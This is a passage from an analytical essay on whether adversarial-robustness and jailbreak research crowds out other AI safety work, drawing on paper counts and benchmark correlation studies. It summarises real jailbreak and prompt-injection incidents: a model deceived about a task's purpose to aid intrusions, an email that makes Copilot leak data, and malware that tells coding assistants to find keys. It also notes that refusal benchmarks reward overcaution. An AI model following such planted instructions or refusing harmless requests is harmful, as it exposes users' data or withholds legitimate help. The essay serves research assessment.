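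A jailbreak can belong to both categories, because a user may attack a model to use it against someone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group jailbroke the model by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, and this helped the group steal the victims' data.

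The companies that publish these reports have an interest in appearing watchful, and each sees only how people use its own products. When someone runs a freely available model on their own computer, its developer has no record of what they do. The reports are good evidence that such misuse happens, but they don't reliably measure how often.

Prompt injection is more clearly an attack on an AI system, because the victim is the user or their employer. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An outsider could have sent an email that made Copilot leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

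A theft that August came close to a prompt injection. Criminals tampered with Nx, a free tool that many programmers use, and their version told AI assistants on the victims' computers to help find passwords and access keys. It then published what it had stolen. Because the criminals' software was already on these computers, they didn't need to hide the instructions in something the assistant was reading.

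### Whether research on language models is closer to practice

Research on language models usually assumes a more realistic attacker. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, and strangers can attack an assistant that reads their emails. Neither attack requires knowing the model's weights or making an invisible change to a given input. Red-teaming, which often looks for such weaknesses, makes up 12 to 19% of safety papers in the two narrow counts.

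Rando and colleagues nevertheless doubt that this research is making progress. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that researchers can no longer say precisely what counts as success, and therefore can't tell whether a defence has improved.

Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge whether a jailbreak has produced a harmful answer. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless. If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 forbidden questions but gives dangerous help in only 15 cases, such a judge will report a success rate of 60% instead of 15%. People without the right expertise may do little better, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

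A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If the defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the filter will block the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful and let through the harmful answers that the judge would have missed. The defence will then get an almost perfect score, although a different judge might find many failures. Researchers also have to check that the protected model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score.

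Tests on commercial chatbots are hard to repeat. Companies sometimes update their models without announcing it, and a product may contain filters that outsiders can't see. If an attack works in March and fails in April, the company may have fixed the underlying weakness or merely blocked that wording.

Prompt injection tests avoid part of the problem because the attacker often wants a concrete action, such as sending an email, and a researcher can check whether the assistant did it. But a realistic test needs an assistant with working tools, such as a mailbox and a calendar, which take effort to build. Many studies therefore simulate the tools and again use a language model as the judge.

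Rando and colleagues discuss the argument that the field has become harder to measure because it has turned to real security problems. Researchers could have studied another toy problem, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but most chose to let attackers write anything. The argument is right that this work is more relevant, but a plausible attack isn't necessarily one that researchers can measure precisely. People do use jailbreaks, yet nobody has a satisfactory way to measure how well a model resists them, whereas researchers can calculate a model's robust accuracy against perturbations precisely without knowing of any criminal who uses them.

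Poor measurement can make a vulnerable model look safe. New models are often harder to attack than old ones, which suggests progress, but Rando and colleagues distinguish between resisting a typical attack and resisting the worst one. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model looks very safe in a test of average attacks, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

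The old gap between the methods in papers and the methods attackers use has also partly returned. Some researchers use algorithms to search for strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards. These strings are usually gibberish, and people still find stronger attacks by writing in ordinary language. People also write most prompt injections by hand, and these often work. A paper on algorithm-generated gibberish may therefore combine a realistic target with an unrealistic method, much like a paper that uses invisible perturbations against a phishing detector.

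Jailbreaks are also sometimes not worth the effort. Someone who wants information that is in any library doesn't need to trick a chatbot, and someone who can run a model without safeguards may not need to defeat another model's. A jailbreak is a more plausible threat when the protected model can do something the alternatives can't, such as carrying out a long series of programming tasks well.

Rando and colleagues suggest that every paper should state whether it aims to improve security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge it by that aim. They think security papers can usefully demonstrate attacks on poorly defined problems if the harm would be clear and immediate, but they would rather scientific papers study narrow, measurable problems, as small perturbations once were. Under that rule, a study of gibberish strings could be good science without considering an attacker,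 but to count as security research it would have to explain why someone would use gibberish instead of a plainly worded request.

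## Whether this work displaces more useful safety research

The last part of the claim is that research on adversarial examples leaves more important safety problems neglected. Even if perturbation attacks are implausible, this doesn't follow without four further premises:

1. Research effort is limited, so work on one subject takes effort away from others.
2. People who study adversarial examples would otherwise study other safety problems.
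3. Those problems matter more.
4. Universities can make progress on them.

The first premise is true in the short run, since a doctoral student who spends three years on perturbation attacks can't spend those years on anything else. Over longer periods, new people join the field. In Silva's count, the share of safety papers on interpretability and related work fell sharply between 2020 and 2025, but their number rose from 19 to about 417. Attack research holds other subjects back only if it uses up something they need, such as experienced supervisors or grants reserved for safety.

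### What these researchers would otherwise study

The least certain premise is that work on adversarial examples displaces more useful safety research. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) found that 91 of the 1,918 papers at NeurIPS 2020 (4.7%) were about attacks that disrupt machine-learning models or defences against those attacks. The Tracker, which leaves out most work on image classifiers, lists 26 safety papers that year at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined. If three in ten of the 91 papers had been about the dangers of advanced AI instead, that total would have roughly doubled.

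The funding of those papers gives little reason to expect such a switch. Civilian government agencies helped fund 60 of the 91, military sources 32 and companies 28, and many papers had more than one source. Only nine listed nonprofits or other funders. An army that funds work on image recognition an enemy can't fool, for example, has little reason to pay the same group to study whether chatbots deceive their developers.

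The same seems true of newer research. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that the Tracker's creators checked, only 150 (16%) had a link to the safety organisations, programmes and funders on their list. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder they found, is acknowledged in 120 of about 2,300 safety papers from all years. If jailbreak research became less popular, many researchers without such ties might work on making chatbots faster or cheaper instead.

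A missing tie doesn't prove a lack of interest, though, since a professor who cares deeply about safety may be funded entirely by government grants. The figure also covers every safety subject, so researchers who study attacks may have more or fewer ties than average.

How many would have to switch depends on how much better the alternative is. Suppose a paper on adversarial examples has value *a*, a paper on a better safety subject has value *b*, and a share *s* of the researchers who leave adversarial examples take up the better subject. If the rest stop doing useful safety work, the change is worthwhile only when

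s × b > a

If other safety papers are four times as valuable as papers on adversarial examples, giving up the adversarial work benefits safety only if more than a quarter of its researchers switch to the better topics. If only 16% would switch, the better papers must be more than six times as valuable. The share who switch or the value of their papers must be higher still if some of the other researchers go on to make AI more capable and thereby more dangerous.

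Rando and colleagues describe how the field moved from image classifiers to language models, but this changed the target of the attacks more than the type of work. A specialist in perturbations can probably move to jailbreaks more easily than to a subject with different methods.

### Why perturbation papers suit publication

Researchers who stop studying perturbation attacks lose a convenient way to produce papers. A program can score the results, students can start work on public models and test images without a company's permission, and reviewers can check a leaderboard to see whether a new defence beats the old ones. Another team can then try to break each new defence. A study of whether a model deceives its developers must first define deception, and reviewers may reject the definition.

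*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks, or standard tests, as implicit competitions that influence where researchers put their effort and funders put their money. A benchmark can have this influence even when nobody believes it describes a real attacker.

The field's values may have a similar effect. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the wider consequences of their work, and 88 of the 91 papers that Albert and colleagues examined had one.

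| What the statement did | Number of the 88 statements |
|---|---|
| Treated robustness as good in itself | 62 |
| Mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans | 58 |
| Assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good | 38 |
| Mentioned a specific use for the work | 36 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

In their statements, researchers mostly mentioned self-driving cars and health care as uses. If a field regards robustness as good in itself, a paper can seem worthwhile without naming an attacker, which fits what Gilmer and colleagues found in their survey of defences. But researchers wrote the statements to satisfy a conference rule, so they may reflect what researchers thought reviewers would accept more than why they chose the subject.

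### More attacks than defences

Another complaint is that the field is better at breaking AI systems than at protecting them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks per defence. The ratio varied enormously between reviews, as these examples show:

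| Subject of the review | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box adversarial examples | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private facts about training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Finding out whether a text was in a language model's training data | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Copying a neural network by taking physical measurements of the hardware | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Avoiding face recognition | 48 | 13 | 3.7 |
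| Speech and speaker recognition | 39 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Filters and other guardrails against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Certified robustness | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |

The reviews in the first and last rows both largely concern adversarial examples. Certified robustness means a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a given limit can alter a model's output, so a review of it naturally cites defences, while a review of attacks cites attacks. The overall ratio of attacks to defences therefore depends on which reviews Zhang included. With duplicates counted, the 16 reviews cite 1.40 attacks per defence. This falls to 1.10 without the review in the first row and rises to 1.92 without the one in the last row.

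Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them. The average was 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the surplus of attacks. If one survey has twice as many attacks as defences and another has half as many, their average ratio is 1.25, although the two imbalances cancel out. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or 1.7 attacks per defence. Four surveys of language models had ratios from 0.8 to 5.1.

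The surplus of attack papers is concentrated at certain conferences. Security conferences had 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that 72% of the papers in their own review of such conferences focused on attacks. The ratio was higher at the computer vision conferences CVPR (4.6), ICCV (10) and ECCV (17). But NeurIPS (0.82), ICML (0.84) and ICLR (0.95), which supply most of the papers in the two narrow safety counts, had slightly more defences than attacks.

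Zhang blames the surplus of attack papers partly on unequal standards of proof. An attack only has to work once, on one version of one model, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the model much less useful. Every new chatbot also gives attackers a new target. But companies often keep their defences secret, so the published record may make defence look rarer than it is. Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and acknowledges that counting citations in reviews isn't the same as counting everything the field publishes.

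If defences are the neglected subject, it is much more plausible that researchers who study attacks would otherwise work on them. Someone who knows how to break a chatbot has many of the skills needed to protect one, and can switch without leaving the field.

### What critics think is missing

Other critics want a bigger shift in research. Those worried about catastrophe point to how few papers study control, scheming and biological weapons, while security practitioners cite the crude tricks criminals use every day.

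*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues for studying the harm that AI products do in ordinary use. It covers papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578) dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

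These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety research. Only about 40% of the papers in these areas counted as safety and reliability research, and those papers made up roughly a sixth of all safety and reliability papers, or less if some fell into more than one area. The keyword search was crude. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", which would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The search for finance papers included any paper containing "financial", even one about predicting share prices.

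The study gives little support to the complaint that work on adversarial examples displaces more useful safety research, because it finds that companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. A company that wanted more research on misleading medical advice would probably have to move people from those subjects rather than from perturbation attacks.

Silva considers harm to particular groups the most serious omission. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 11% mention direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this contrast comes from Silva's definitions, which normally class a paper on discrimination as ethics. But race is also rare in the whole collection, where Silva found only 254 papers focused on it (0.4%), 55% of them from the three ethics conferences.

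Albert and colleagues also worry about people whom AI systems harm, but they want to redirect attack research rather than reduce it. Someone could use attack techniques to alter photographs so that a surveillance system can't recognise the people in them, or to check whether a company trained its model on data taken without consent. On this view, the attacker may be the person who needs protection, and making every model robust could help the system's operator at that person's expense.

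The views differ on how to weigh present harm against a possible future disaster. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, as saying that other problems cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Silva replies that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism has already had catastrophic effects. Someone who accepts Tegmark's reasoning and thinks extinction is a real possibility will put control research ahead of research on biased hiring tools, while someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may do the opposite.

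Despite this disagreement, each critic could name a better use of time than another defence that slightly raises robust accuracy. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for routine perturbation papers. It is weaker for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which matter both to people worried about misuse of advanced AI and to companies whose assistants read email.

### Whether the label "safety" tracks progress

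Moving researchers to other safety topics helps only if progress on those topics makes systems safer. A model's score on a safety benchmark may rise only because the model has become better at reading and reasoning. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put all the tests on a common scale. They then combined each chatbot's results into a single capability score, using the weighting that best separated the models (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

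ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%, and they treat anything below 40% as low. For image models, they used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

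Their results for adversarial robustness fall into two groups:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that models find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
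| GCG | Jailbreaks that an algorithm builds from strings of characters | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Images with small perturbations (up to 8/255) | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

More capable models did better on the first four tests, so a developer could raise those scores without doing safety research. More capable models did somewhat worse on the other four, which included perturbation attacks.

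Some benchmarks for other safety subjects closely track capability, which weakens the case for moving researchers from perturbation attacks to those subjects. The correlation with capability was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 77.7% and 88.8% for two tests used to study scalable oversight. A researcher who left perturbation attacks to raise scores on these tests might achieve only what a larger model would have achieved anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the same study, recommends working on safety problems that scale doesn't solve. In 2024, that advice favoured perturbation attacks and jailbreaks over several subjects that critics might consider more important.

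However, Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test useful. For example, a test of whether a chatbot's answers contain an even number of words would probably have a low correlation. A high correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement. If the richest companies build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety, a benchmark that measures the results of that spending will correlate with capability.

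### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Newer models may have begun to resist jailbreaks better as they become more capable. Ren and colleagues' three correlations for jailbreaks were all negative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their scores on two knowledge tests and found a correlation of 0.08 for 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 for a larger group of 41 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). However, the two studies used different attacks and models, and the difference between 0.08 and 0.34 could also be due to chance.

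Wang and colleagues illustrate how misleading a small sample of models can be. Among seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

They also found that a model could do well on one benchmark without telling safe behaviour from unsafe. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, F1, combines precision and recall. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

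F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could to some extent tell the two kinds of record apart.

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. They caution that this may be because a concept such as bias has several aspects, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is bad. But accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

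Desai and colleagues had no separate group for adversarial robustness, but they found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A jailbreak defence can therefore do well on a refusal benchmark by making a chatbot overcautious. Researchers who moved from studying perturbation attacks to working on these defences could raise that score without making a better product.

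### Whether universities can make progress

The fourth premise, that this work displaces more useful safety research, depends on what researchers could study instead. Outsiders have difficulty studying harm in everyday use because companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes that companies share these records in a form that protects users' privacy, with limited samples for verified academics and deeper access for accredited auditors who agree to keep the records confidential. Without such access, a professor who gave up perturbation attacks to study how a medical chatbot affects patients might have little data to work with.

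Even so, universities already publish more research on the high-stakes areas than companies do. They published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but 3.2 times as many on those areas, including 53 papers on misinformation compared with the companies' eight.

Outsiders can also check whether safety tests work. Five independent researchers ran the study of agent benchmarks, and they accessed all their models over the internet. Building defences can be harder. Zhang notes that protecting a neural network from physical measurements may require new hardware, which a university can design but can't put into every product.

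We can't tell from paper counts whether universities could do more research on control and scheming. There may be few papers because hardly anyone has tried, because good experiments are difficult, or because the researchers publish elsewhere. A funder should respond differently in each case.

### Why a small share does not show neglect

A subject is neglected if one more paper on it would do more good than one more paper on something else. A subject's share of existing papers doesn't measure this. A city that spends 2% of its budget on its fire service may reach every fire in time, while one that spends 10% may have too few fire engines.

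Whether jailbreak research displaces more useful work depends on what the next paper on each topic would add. Suppose 300 papers a year study jailbreaks and ten study control. Control deserves the effort if the next jailbreak paper would only repeat an old trick on a new chatbot, while the next control paper would show how to stop an agent from deleting a company's files. But if ten teams are already working on the only two control questions anyone knows how to answer, an eleventh may add less than a good defence against prompt injection would.

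The argument that this work draws researchers away from neglected safety problems is strongest for routine defences against small pixel changes that are presented as improving security. The researchers who develop them have limited time, and there are better uses for it, some of which are feasible at universities, including defences for language models. The argument for a larger move, from adversarial examples in general to control or scheming, lacks evidence that researchers would make that move. Someone could look for that evidence by checking what authors on Carlini's list worked on after they stopped publishing on adversarial examples.
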